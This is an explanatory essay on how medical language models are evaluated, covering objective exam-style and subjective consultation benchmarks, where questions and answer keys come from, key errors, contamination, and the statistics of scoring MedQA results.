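# What objective and subjective benchmark tasks show about medical language models

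## The two kinds of medical test and what their scores mean

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to answer or continue the text it is given. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. People ask them about symptoms and medicines, clinicians have begun to use them at work, and some developers train versions especially for medicine. Researchers mostly use benchmarks to find out how good the medical answers are. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as a fixed dataset of tasks with a scoring procedure. Benchmarks make models easy to compare because every model is given the same tasks and scored by the same rules.

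Each question or task in a benchmark is called an item. Objective tasks are items with an answer key, meaning the answers that the benchmark's authors accept as correct, so a computer can check a model's answer against it. They include multiple-choice questions, fill-in-the-blank questions and searches for a known document. Subjective tasks ask for an answer in free text, and a grader has to decide how good it is. The grader may be a physician, a lay person or a second language model, which researchers call an LLM judge. The typical subjective task in medicine is the consumer consultation, a health question from a lay person.

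The terms "objective" and "subjective" come from schoolteaching. The University of Illinois guide *Improving Your Test Questions* counts multiple-choice and completion items as objective, and essays as subjective because different readers can give the same essay different marks. Medical researchers use different names for the same split. *Accuracy of Large Language Models When Answering Clinical Research Questions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses "objective" and "open-ended" for questions, while *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) sorts 30 medical benchmarks into "verifiable" and "open-ended" ones. Objective questions are much more common. In the 168 studies that Wang and colleagues pooled, models answered 33,838 multiple-choice questions and only 2,026 open-ended ones.

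### What the labels leave out

An "objective" test is objective only in its scoring, since writing the answer key takes plenty of judgement. The item-writing guide from NBME (2021), which develops US medical licensing exams, includes a sample question about a 32-year-old man who had a respiratory infection ten days ago and whose limbs have been growing weaker for four days. The keyed diagnosis is Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves. The other four options, including poliomyelitis, are not completely wrong, so the key depends on experts agreeing that they are less likely.

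Experts do not always agree with a test's answer key. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) had clinicians answer 319 hard questions from MedQA, a widely used set in the style of the US licensing exam, without seeing the key. On 97 of the questions, neither of two clinicians arrived at the keyed answer. These are not necessarily all errors in the key, because the selection favoured questions that GPT-4 had got wrong, and some of the clinicians had trained in British practice while the exam assumes American practice.

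Answer keys can also be unreliable when the answers are numbers. MedCalc-Bench asks models for clinical calculations. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) ran five copies of an AI auditor over the benchmark's 1,047 test items, and the auditor flagged 279 of the keyed answers (26.6%) as likely errors. Some of these answers relied on a finding wrongly extracted from the patient's note, and others combined the findings wrongly.

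Some exam questions have a single right answer only because of the options listed with them. In *Automatic Evaluation of Healthcare LLMs Beyond Question-Answering*, Arias-Duart, Martin-Torres and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite questions from Spanish specialist-training exams as open-ended questions. They later discarded 961 of the 3,730 rewritten questions because more than one answer was valid without the options.

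Free-text answers can be scored against quite strict criteria. MedBench, a Chinese benchmark, scores its subjective questions by how many predefined key points the answer covers, according to *Benchmarking Chinese Medical LLMs* (2025). In *ClinBench-HPB* (2025), a benchmark on diseases of the liver, pancreas and bile ducts, the model writes its diagnoses and LLM judges check them against a list of the patient's actual diseases, including the anatomical site and the cause. HealthBench, from OpenAI, uses a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria that an answer should meet or avoid. These criteria leave less to judgment, but all three tasks are still subjective because a person or a program has to decide whether the answer satisfies them.

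### One fact, four tests

Crushing chest pain that lasts more than a few minutes and spreads to an arm may be a heart attack, and the person needs an ambulance. A benchmark could test this undisputed fact in any of these forms.

| Form | What the model receives | What earns the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | A man of 61 has had crushing chest pain for 40 minutes. It spreads to his left arm and he is sweating. What should he do? (A) Take an antacid (B) Book a clinic visit (C) Call an ambulance (D) Take ibuprofen and rest | The letter C |
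| Fill-in-the-blank | "A person with crushing chest pain that spreads to the arm should immediately call ____." | Any phrase on the list of accepted answers, such as "an ambulance" |
| Retrieval | The query "chest pain left arm when to call ambulance" and a collection of health pages | A page that the key marks as relevant, near the top of the results |
| Consumer consultation | "Dad's chest has been tight since dinner and now his arm aches. He says it's heartburn and doesn't want a fuss. Can I give him an antacid and see how he is in the morning?" | A grader's verdict on the whole reply |

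Choosing C shows that the model can pick out the right action once someone else has gathered the warning signs and listed that action as an option. A random guess would be right one time in four. The blank is harder to guess, and a correct word there shows recall, though the sentence already says that a call is necessary. The answer key also has to include alternatives such as "999", "911" and "paramedics". A good retrieval result shows that the system can find the right page, but not whether it could apply that page to a particular man's pain.

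The message about Dad contains the same fact but makes it harder to recognize, because the writer has explained the emergency away and asks about an antacid. A good reply has to address what the question leaves out, reject the plan, and say in the first line to call an ambulance, in words that will persuade a worried relative to overrule a reluctant father. A reply can state the fact correctly and still fail, for instance if it first mentions a heart attack in the fifth paragraph, after advice about spicy food. The grader has to decide how heavily to count that. One good reply doesn't prove much, because a model that sends everybody to hospital would also pass, so the benchmark also needs cases of harmless chest pain.

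### Construct, validity, reliability and precision

According to the NBME guide, the purpose of a test is to permit inferences beyond its items to the larger domain they come from. Four terms from psychological and educational testing describe what can go wrong with those inferences.

A *construct* is the ability a test is meant to measure. Medical knowledge is one construct, and giving safe advice to lay people is another. Researchers can't measure either one directly, so they have to infer it from answers.

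*Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct. A high score on multiple-choice chest pain items may be decent evidence that a model knows the signs of a heart attack, but poor evidence that it would have handled the message about Dad. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from all fields and found that only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity.

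*Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) tests validity experimentally by pairing each MedQA question with ten real hospital notes in which the physician's assessment and plan contained the correct drug or diagnosis. GPT-4 answered 71% of the exam questions correctly and 28% of the real cases. Its accuracy was 29% on real cases matched to exam questions it had answered correctly, so success on an exam question predicted almost nothing about success on the matching cases. For Llama 3, an open model from Meta, the link was somewhat stronger (56%, against 48% on real cases overall). The result is a proof of concept with limitations, since GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes and two patients with the same diagnosis may have little else in common.

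*Reliability* is how consistent scores remain when the items, graders or runs change. If one physician thinks a reply about chest pain could cause harm and another thinks it harmless, the harm score depends on who graded it. Scores can also vary between runs because a model may answer the same question differently the second time.

*Measurement precision* is how small the random error in a score is. For a percentage correct, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share correct and n is the number of items. A model that gets 70 of 100 emergency questions right has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 61% to 79%. For 700 right out of 1,000, the interval is about 67% to 73%. Adding items improves precision but not validity, so a long test of the wrong construct gives a precise but irrelevant score.

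### MultiMedQA and Med-PaLM

*Large language models encode clinical knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2023), from a team at Google, is the best-known early attempt to combine exam questions with consumer questions. Its benchmark, MultiMedQA, contains seven sets of questions. Four are multiple choice: MedQA; MedMCQA, from Indian medical entrance exams; PubMedQA, where the model reads a research abstract and answers yes, no or maybe; and the medical topics of MMLU, a general collection of exam questions. The other three contain consumer questions. LiveQA has questions that people sent to the US National Library of Medicine, MedicationQA has questions about drugs, and HealthSearchQA, which the team compiled, has 3,173 common search-engine questions such as "Is blood in phlegm serious?"

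The main model tested was Flan-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters and extra training in following instructions. It set records on the exams, scoring 67.6% on MedQA (more than 17 percentage points above the previous best), 57.6% on MedMCQA, and 79.0% on PubMedQA, where a single human rater scores 78.0%.

Singhal and colleagues used human judgement to assess answers to the consumer questions. LiveQA and MedicationQA came with reference answers, but the team set these aside, partly because such answers often came from librarians or automated tools. They drew 140 questions from the three consumer sets and had clinicians write new answers. Nine other clinicians from the US, the UK and India then rated the human and model answers without knowing which was which, and five lay people in India judged helpfulness. The table also covers Med-PaLM, an adapted version of Flan-PaLM.

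| Share of answers that... | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| agree with scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
| omit important information | 47.6% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
| contain wrong or inappropriate content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |
| could lead to harm | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| are helpful, according to lay raters | 60.6% | 80.3% | 91.1% |

The model with the record exam score left something important out of nearly half its free-text answers, and the physicians thought almost three in ten could lead to harm. A reader who had seen only the exam results would not have known about either problem. The difference between 67.6 and 61.9 does not measure the effect of switching to free text, because the questions and the scoring also differ.

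The team made Med-PaLM by training a short numerical prefix, which goes in front of every question, on 65 example answers from clinicians. Flan-PaLM's own parameters stayed the same, so much of what the physicians had objected to was probably the way Flan-PaLM answered, more than any lack of stored medical knowledge. The results in the table fit this explanation. Omissions fell by two thirds, while wrong content rose slightly. Singhal and colleagues suggest the rise may have come from longer answers, which leave more room for mistakes.

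The near-tie between Med-PaLM and the clinicians on harm ratings deserves less weight than it has sometimes been given. Only one clinician rated each answer, so we don't know how often a second would have agreed. With 140 questions, the gap between 5.9% and 5.7% amounts to less than one answer. Singhal and colleagues call the harm ratings subjective estimates. The clinicians' answers also contained wrong content much less often than Med-PaLM's.

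Anyone with an answer key can easily score a new model on the MedQA part of MultiMedQA, but repeating the consumer half as the Google team ran it means finding clinicians to read another 140 answers for every new model. Med-PaLM 2 reached 86.5% on MedQA in June 2023, according to *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, and *MedXpertQA* (2025) lists OpenAI's o1 at 96.0%. Warner and colleagues now describe the suite as mostly saturated, meaning that nearly all strong models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them.

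## Where the questions and the accepted answers come from

Exam boards and exam-preparation companies wrote most of the multiple-choice questions that researchers give to medical models. These questions were for students and doctors, and the researchers collected them from the web. The free-text questions come from more varied sources, including a search engine, a Reddit forum and the message log of a commercial chatbot.

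### Exam questions

Much of MedQA probably never appeared in a licensing exam, although it has a reputation as one. In *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) mixed real exam questions with mock ones. For the American part, they list three websites, Medbullets, AMBOSS and Lecturio, which are question banks for students preparing for the exam. Someone imitating the examiners therefore probably wrote the typical question, and the accepted answer is the question bank's. The American part, which is in English, has 12,723 questions, and 1,273 of these form the usual test set. Another 34,251 questions come from mainland China and 14,123 from Taiwan. To stay within copyright law, the team deleted one wrong option at random from each American question, which raised the chance of guessing correctly from one in five to one in four.

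MedMCQA, from India, is much larger, at 193,155 questions. Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2022), in *MedMCQA*, took about 95% of them from mock tests and online practice series and kept the real exams for evaluation. The test set has 6,150 questions from one entrance exam for postgraduate training, going back to 1991, and the development set has 4,183 from another. The team removed questions that needed an image or a table, and any containing a word on a hand-made list that included "graph", "map" and "India". Excluding "India" presumably removed many questions about Indian disease patterns and health programmes, which an Indian doctor needs to know.

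CMExam draws on China's national medical licensing exam. According to *Benchmarking Large Language Models on CMExam* (2023), the team collected 96,161 past questions online and kept 68,119 after discarding duplicates and questions that relied on images or tables. The exam doesn't include explanations, so the team took them from exam-preparation websites and found one for 85% of the questions. CMExam also asks models to explain their choices and compares their explanations with those from the websites, even where the answer key comes from the exam authority.

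*HEAD-QA* (2019) uses exams for specialist posts in the Spanish health system and includes an English version. According to *Interpretable Multi-Step Reasoning with Knowledge Extraction on Complex Healthcare Question Answering* (2020), it has 6,765 questions from 2013 to 2017 in medicine, nursing, pharmacology, psychology, biology and chemistry, so many of them test people who are not doctors. Pal and colleagues list exactly twice as many, probably because they counted both languages. *HEAD-QA v2* (Correa-Guillén, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares, 2025) extended the set to over 12,000 questions from ten years of exams.

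### Research abstracts and drug labels

Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019) took the questions in *PubMedQA* from the titles of research articles rather than from examiners. They found about 760,000 articles in PubMed, a search engine for biomedical papers, that have a question as their title. One such question is whether taking statins before bypass surgery reduces atrial fibrillation afterwards. The model must answer from the article's abstract, with the conclusion removed.

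Two medical-degree candidates, only one of whom could read the article's conclusion, labelled 1,000 of these questions. They discussed their disagreements and dropped any question they could not settle, which removed some of the most ambiguous cases. The accepted answer is the conclusion the researchers drew from their own data, whether or not later studies supported it. That answer is "yes" for 55.2% of the questions, so a program that always answered "yes" would get more than half right.

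Some newer benchmarks take both their questions and their accepted answers from reference texts. For RxQA and TreatmentPC, a language model writes multiple-choice questions from US drug labels and checks the accepted answers against the label. Pharmacists then review RxQA but not TreatmentPC. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, show how the automatic checks can go wrong. They wrote a question about a real patient whose recurring pancreatitis cleared up on the drug ivacaftor, a use the label does not cover. Both of RxQA's automatic checks, run on Google's Gemini, accepted "ineffective" as the correct answer. Gemini answered correctly once it had the published case report. Labels exist to limit what manufacturers may advertise, and in some fields 30–80% of prescribing is off-label.

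### Questions from the public and from physicians

HealthSearchQA's search queries have no reference answers and include almost no information about the person searching. LiveQA and MedicationQA contain more detailed questions sent to the National Library of Medicine. Their reference answers are mostly passages from health websites such as MedlinePlus, and they vary in quality. *M-QALM* (Subramanian, Schlegel and colleagues, 2024) assembled 22 medical question sets but used only 131 LiveQA questions, chosen partly because experts had rated their answers highly enough.

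MedRedQA comes from AskDocs, a Reddit forum where anyone can post a health question and moderators check the credentials of the professionals who reply. Abrar, Sermet and Demir (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models on Consumer Health Questions*, describe it as 51,000 questions, each with the highest-voted professional answer. They treat the votes as a consensus on quality. That seems generous, because each accepted answer is one professional's opinion of a stranger's post, and the voters are forum readers who may reward a reply for being kind or funny.

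*A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering* (Hosseini, Sin and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account of filtering. They began with all 4,271 messages, in 1,693 conversations, that users had typed into Lavita's medical chatbot over three and a half months. Removing duplicates, the site's own sample questions and messages in other languages left 2,698. GPT-4 then picked out the messages that asked a direct medical question and corrected their spelling and grammar. After a check that the wording had not changed too much, 1,446 remained. A human reader cut these to 1,298, and merging questions with similar meanings left the final 1,077.

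This benchmark has no answer key, so three doctors compared pairs of model answers. They specialized in radiology and pathology, where advising patients is a small part of the job. The cleaning also removed some of what makes real messages difficult. For example, nobody can answer the medical question "What dose of spermidine did they use?" without the earlier messages, but the team treated each message on its own.

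Physicians wrote some of the conversations in HealthBench, and a language model generated the rest. Physicians also supplied the scoring criteria. Its successor, HealthBench Professional, has 525 conversations started by medical professionals and 1,135 criteria. Invented conversations can include emergencies that rarely appear in message logs, but their questions are the ones physicians expect or models generate, which may differ from what people ask.

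| Dataset | Size | Source of questions | Answer format | Origin of key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (English) | 12,723 | US exams and question banks | One of four options | Exams and question banks |
| MedMCQA | 193,155 | Indian entrance exams and mock tests | Four options | Exams and mock tests |
| CMExam | 68,119 | Chinese licensing exam | Five options | Exam answers collected online |
| HEAD-QA | 6,765 | Spanish specialist exams | Multiple choice | Exams |
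| PubMedQA | 1,000 labelled | Titles of research articles | Yes, no or maybe | Two medical-degree candidates |
| HealthSearchQA | 3,173 | Common search queries | Free text | None |
| LiveQA | About 660 | Questions to a medical library | Free text | Mostly health websites |
| MedicationQA | About 674 | Questions to a medical library | Free text | Mostly health websites |
| MedRedQA | 51,000 | Posts on AskDocs | Free text | Top-voted professional reply |
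| Lavita benchmark | 1,077 | Messages to a medical chatbot | Free text | None; doctors compare answers |
| HealthBench | 5,000 conversations | Physicians and a language model | Free text | Physicians' criteria |

### What lay people leave out

One MedQA question describes a 27-year-old man who has had pain on urinating for three days. It mentions unprotected sex on a trip to Cancun, his diabetes, his temperature and pulse, white cells in his urine and a negative culture. The task is to identify the most likely cause, which is chlamydia. The question's author has already supplied the history, examination findings and test results, and decided what to ask. A real man with the same infection might write that it burns when he pees and ask whether his diabetes is getting worse, without mentioning the trip.

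Abrar and colleagues note that laypeople's questions use informal words, lack medical terms and are often vague, and that people struggle to ask for the information they need. Exam questions remove these obstacles. They also need one best answer, so they cannot easily test what to do when the facts are inconclusive. MedMCQA and CMExam exclude questions with images, so a good score on them is not evidence that a model can read a heart tracing or recognize a rash.

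The public sources also have gaps. AskDocs attracts people who use Reddit, write in English and can wait for a reply, so it probably has fewer emergencies than a clinic's telephone line. A list of common searches leaves out rare problems. Lavita's users chose to consult a chatbot in its first months, so they may be younger or more comfortable with technology than most patients.

### Contamination

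Most of these questions were on the web, often next to their answers, before they became part of a benchmark, so a model may have been trained on them. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), an audit of 56 medical benchmarks, found that unmitigated risks of such contamination were widespread. Developers of closed models don't disclose their training data, so outsiders have to check for contamination by testing what a model can reproduce.

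In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave twelve models only the answer options from 2,576 questions and asked them to write the question that went with each set. The questions came from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets, a newer set of exam-practice cases. A language model judged whether each attempt matched the original. Qwen 3.7 Plus rebuilt 26.8% of the hidden questions, GPT-5.6 Luna 25.9% and the weakest model 9.3%. The judge seems reliable here, since it accepted 119 of 120 paraphrases of real questions and rejected all 156 deliberate mismatches.

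A model may be able to rebuild a question it does not remember. If all four options name clotting disorders, for example, it can guess that the patient bruises easily, and a model that knows more medicine will guess better. The effect on scores also looks modest. The models averaged 88.4% on the questions they could rebuild, 81.0% on the rest and 82.3% overall, so leaving out every rebuilt question would lower their average by 1.3 percentage points. The true effect could be larger, because a model may have seen a question and still be unable to rebuild it. But Nananukul and Kejriwal looked at questions that only the larger of two models from the same company answered correctly. The larger model could rebuild a smaller share of these than of its questions overall, which would be odd if its advantage came from memory.

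One defence is to keep the answers secret. MedMCQA does this for its test questions, so developers have to submit their models' answers for scoring. But Subramanian and colleagues, and Nananukul and Kejriwal, used the development questions instead, whose answers are public. Nananukul and Kejriwal recommend keeping a set of questions private, releasing new ones regularly, and reporting separate scores for questions that appeared after a model's training ended.

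### Wrong answers in the key

Google's *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024) contains the fullest check of MedQA's answer key. At least three US physicians answered each of the 1,273 test questions, assessed the keyed answer and noted any missing information. The team repeatedly sampled committees of three from the physicians who reviewed each question, and counted a fault only if the committee was unanimous. On this basis, 3.8% of the questions lacked information such as a figure or a laboratory result, 2.9% probably had a wrong key and 0.7% had more than one correct answer. When the team used majority votes instead, it discarded up to 20.9% of the questions as uncertain.

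These percentages matter more as scores rise. The best models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's comparison scored 94.7% on MedQA, which leaves 68 wrong answers. The three kinds of fault affect about 94 questions in total if they do not overlap. A small lead among the top models may therefore show only that one model agrees more often with doubtful answers in the key.

The clinicians' disagreements with the key in *FindTheFlaws* suggest a much higher error rate, but that rate is an unreliable estimate for MedQA as a whole because the questions were selected to be hard. The clinicians also saw GPT-4's long answers, four out of five of which were wrong according to the key, and these may have persuaded some of them.

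A method that takes less work is to look for questions that every model gets wrong. Nananukul and Kejriwal found 107 such questions among 3,076, and on 94 of them at least eight of the twelve models agreed on the same "wrong" answer. Of the 107, 48 came from MedMCQA, 42 from PubMedQA and only 12 from MedQA. One PubMedQA title asks whether the Barthel index, a scale of everyday abilities, is adequate on its own for measuring how stroke patients fare. The accepted answer is yes, but all twelve models answered no.

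Claude Opus 5.5 flagged the answer key as wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107 questions, and for 60 of the 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed. No clinician confirmed these flags, and models trained on similar text can make the same mistake. Removing all 125 flagged questions left the order of the twelve models unchanged, so the faults seem to affect scores more than broad rankings.

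Some defects are obvious from reading the question. A physician who reviewed samples for Warner and colleagues found a MedQA question that refers to "the summary above" but includes none. A MedMCQA question asks for the "screening area" for trachoma, an eye infection, but offers four age ranges as answers. Answer keys that a model helped to produce contain stranger errors. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* reports a physiologically impossible value in the answer key of MedCalc-Bench, a set of clinical calculations, perhaps because GPT-4 had confused haemoglobin with albumin. Another keyed answer included a correction for high blood sugar although the patient's blood sugar was low.

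### Answers that depend on the year and the country

An answer key can become outdated within a few years. MedMCQA's test questions span more than three decades, and treatment has changed a good deal since 1991. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) gives an idea of how often the edition matters. An automatic checker flagged 606 statements in models' answers as contradicting European heart guidelines. On review, 284 did contradict them, and 37 followed a different version of the guidelines from the one in the checker's collection. Most of the others were the checker's mistakes. Many of the 606 statements repeat the same claim, so the proportions are rough.

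The accepted answer can also depend on the country. The most common disease category in CMExam's test set is traditional medicine, where a correct answer on the Chinese exam can have no counterpart in an American one. *Beyond the Rubric* (2025) applied HealthBench to Myna Bolo, an Indian chatbot for sexual and reproductive health. Some answers lost marks for citing Indian law or prices because the criteria were based on US legal protections and costs in dollars. Assumptions about diet also caused problems. These are selected examples, so they show that the problem exists but not how much it changes a total score.

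*A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) acknowledges the same weakness in its own criteria, which mainly cite British and American guidance. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) is an attempt to correct it for Japan, using a version of HealthBench that clinicians reviewed for that country.

### Guidelines or expert opinion

In *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) argue that HealthBench has a more basic problem than a few American assumptions, because its criteria rest on physicians' opinions rather than stronger clinical evidence. The benchmark may therefore make regional habits and personal quirks the standard for everyone. The problem is worst for poorer countries, because the benchmark has few questions on neglected tropical diseases and its criteria may conflict with local guidelines.

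The Kenyan team's remedy is to tie each criterion to a particular version of a clinical practice guideline, the set of recommendations that a medical society or health authority publishes. Criteria with better evidence would count for more, based on ratings from GRADE, a system for grading medical evidence. Context could override the guideline, and patients' outcomes would be added later. The team wants to use these criteria to both train and test models. But *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that the team ran no evaluation, so nobody knows whether the criteria would rank models differently.

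Others have since built something similar. *GAPS* (2025) argues that HealthBench gives no clear reason for weighting some criteria more than others, and generates its own criteria automatically from guidelines. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) links every medical criterion to a passage in a collection of about 40,000 documents and records the version, the region and the patients it applies to, so readers can see when a criterion is out of date or applies to another country. The criteria still rest partly on expert opinion, because the collection includes professional consensus statements and textbooks.

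Kaul and Khurshid give the best reply. They also distrust expert opinion but don't think guidelines are a good substitute. Committees update guidelines slowly and have to keep them simple enough to follow, and doctors are not legally bound by them. Their example is an 87-year-old woman with heart failure and swollen ankles. Her physician realized that the drug diltiazem was causing the swelling, stopped the drug, and reduced the diuretic she was taking for the swelling. OpenEvidence, a medical AI service that described its answer as guideline-directed, advised increasing the diuretic. A grader relying only on the guideline might well have preferred that answer.

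Kaul and Khurshid also found that about 86% of the criteria on clinical facts or decisions in HealthBench Professional match a passage in a guideline or a similar authority. They did not check HealthBench in this way, but if the same is true there, physicians already largely do what Mutisya and colleagues ask for, though without saying which guideline they used. In practice, doctors follow guidelines only about 55% to 60% of the time, so physicians who write criteria may be looking up the official answer instead of drawing on their experience, which was the reason for asking them.

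Kaul and Khurshid would rather judge treatment advice by what happened to real patients. Patient outcomes could show whether a drug helps people like the woman with the swollen ankles, but they are less useful for judging how to persuade a frightened relative to call an ambulance. Kaul and Khurshid accept that people must judge qualities such as empathy. Naming the guideline, its year and its country is still worthwhile despite their criticism, because it lets readers check the factual criteria. Experts are still needed, because Mutisya and colleagues allow context to override a guideline, and someone has to decide when it should.

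## How multiple-choice tests are scored and how precise they are

The precision of a multiple-choice score depends mostly on the number of questions. How useful the score is for ranking models also depends on how hard the questions are, and most MedQA questions are now too easy for this.

### From prompt to score

The model receives the question, the lettered options and an instruction, which usually asks for only a letter. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, told 71 models that they were taking a closed-book medical exam and forbade any explanation. A program then finds the letter in the reply and compares it with the answer key. Accuracy is the number of matches divided by the number of questions.

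How a test handles unusable replies can change a model's score considerably. Luo and colleagues' program counts any departure from the required format as a failure, so a model can pick the right drug and still lose the mark. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) sent a question again up to ten times if the request failed or the reply contained no usable answer, and marked it wrong if every attempt failed. They did not retry usable wrong answers. The retries raised the score of GLM-5, an open model, from 89.71% to 94.97%, so more than five percentage points of apparent medical error had a technical cause.

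Some researchers score the model's probabilities instead of its written reply. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it gives every possible next token a probability. A program can read the probabilities of A, B, C and D and take the highest as the model's answer. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends using the probability of the correct letter as the score, so a model that puts 70% on the right option gets 0.7 of a mark. This removes the randomness of drawing a single answer, but it only works if the model answers immediately, and many current models reason at length first.

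Many teams instead set the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to zero. Miller advises against this. On a hypothetical true-or-false test where a model's chance of being right varies evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, asking each question many times at the normal temperature and averaging the results can remove up to two thirds of the variance in the score. At zero, the model always gives the answer it was more likely to give, so it is always right on questions where its chance was above 50% and always wrong where it was below. The variance is then as large as with a single answer per question at the normal temperature, and repeating the questions can't reduce it.

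### The margin of error

The standard error of a test score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the proportion of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For a model that scores 90% on MedQA's 1,273 test questions, the standard error is 0.84 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, or about plus or minus 1.6 points, which runs from 88.4% to 91.6%. Halving that margin would take four times as many questions. A model that scores 88% on the 303-question MedBullets test has a margin of plus or minus 3.7 points.

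The formula assumes that the questions are a random sample from a much larger population of similar questions. The interval therefore covers chance variation in which 1,273 questions were selected, but not errors in the answer key or contamination. The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, which is wrong when several of them concern the same passage. On one reading-comprehension benchmark, Miller found that accounting for this dependence tripled the standard error. The problem is small for MedQA, in which Freyer and colleagues report only two pairs of questions with a shared clinical context.

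### Current scores on MedQA

In October 2026, Freyer and colleagues gave the whole MedQA test to 15 configurations of ordinary generative models and 13 decision models. A configuration is a model set to a particular level of reasoning. A decision model picks one of the listed options and gives a probability for each, instead of writing text. The table shows 12 of the 28 results.

| Model | Type | Correct of 1,273 | Accuracy | 95% interval |
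|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, low effort | Generative | 1,233 | 96.86% | 95.75–97.68% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | Generative | 1,232 | 96.78% | 95.66–97.62% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, low effort | Generative | 1,216 | 95.52% | 94.24–96.53% |
| GPT-6 Luna, high effort | Generative | 1,212 | 95.21% | 93.89–96.25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, low effort | Generative | 1,211 | 95.13% | 93.81–96.18% |
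| Kimi K2.5, with reasoning | Generative | 1,203 | 94.50% | 93.11–95.62% |
| Qwen3.8 Max, low effort | Generative | 1,141 | 89.63% | 87.84–91.19% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 1,134 | 89.08% | 87.25–90.68% |
| JEV 1.13 | Decision | 1,124 | 88.30% | 86.41–89.95% |
| Kimi K2.5, reasoning off | Generative | 1,082 | 85.00% | 82.93–86.85% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, no reasoning | Generative | 997 | 78.32% | 75.97–80.50% |
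| Kev 4B | Decision | 862 | 67.71% | 65.10–70.23% |

For comparison, Nananukul and Kejriwal put the human passing score at 60% and the human expert score at 87%. Switching off reasoning lowered Kimi K2.5's score by 9.5 points. Raising the reasoning effort had much less effect, changing three models' scores by between −0.94 and +1.34 points, and chance could explain each change. The decision models were cheap and often answered in under half a second, but the best of them scored below 90%.

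Some MedQA questions refer to images that the models never received. Warner and colleagues mention one that nobody can answer without the heart tracing it refers to. Freyer and colleagues flagged 108 questions that might have this problem, and leaving them out changed no model's score by more than 1.1 points.

### Points for guessing

Random guessing would score about 25% on MedQA. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4, so guessing raises weak models' scores more than strong models' scores. Under these assumptions, a score of 90% corresponds to knowing 86.7% of the answers, and Kev 4B's 67.71% to knowing about 57%.

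The correction for guessing is rough because few guesses are completely blind. A model that can rule out two of the four options will guess right half the time, and a grader who sees only the chosen letter cannot tell which answers were guesses. The order of the options can also influence which one the model picks.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

JEV, a decision model from the company TypeSafe, scored 88.30%, and Kimi K2.5 without reasoning scored 85.00%. Their confidence intervals overlap slightly, but both models answered the same questions, so comparing their answers question by question is a more sensitive test of the difference. Both were right on 1,021 questions and both were wrong on 88, so only the other 164 help show which model is better. Of these, JEV alone was right on 103 and Kimi alone on 61. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would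 occur about once in a thousand tests.

The 95% interval for JEV's lead is 1.41 to 5.26 points. If the two models had answered different sets of questions, the interval would be wider, roughly 0.7 to 5.9 points. Miller gives the standard error of a paired difference as √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B), where SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two scores and r is the correlation between the models' results across the questions. Models tend to get the same questions wrong, so r is usually positive, which makes the paired comparison more precise.

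Testing many pairs creates another problem, because some will seem to differ by chance. Freyer and colleagues made 273 comparisons, so they set a stricter threshold. JEV's lead over Kimi only just passed that threshold, and 30 of the comparisons did not pass it.

A paired comparison requires each model's result on every question, but leaderboards often give only totals. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports that, across more than 100,000 pairs of models on general benchmarks, the standard error of a paired difference is usually about the same as that of one model's score. If this rule of thumb holds for MedQA, a lead of fewer than 14 questions between models that score about 96% could easily be due to chance. GPT-6.1 Sol's lead over Gemini 3.8 Flash is below that threshold, at one question, and its lead over DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is above it, at 17.

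### What repeat runs showed

Freyer and colleagues ran the 13 decision models three times each. Four of them, including GPT-6 Luna Decisions, chose the same option every time they gave a valid answer. The least consistent, Solar Decide, gave the same answer in all three runs on 92.3% of the questions. Its accuracy was similar in each run (82.64%, 82.33% and 82.80%) because the changes nearly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 31 right answers became wrong and 27 wrong answers became right. A model's accuracy can therefore stay about the same while quite a few of its answers change, which would matter to a patient who asked one of those questions.

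The generative models had only one run each, so the comparison provides no evidence of how much their scores would vary.

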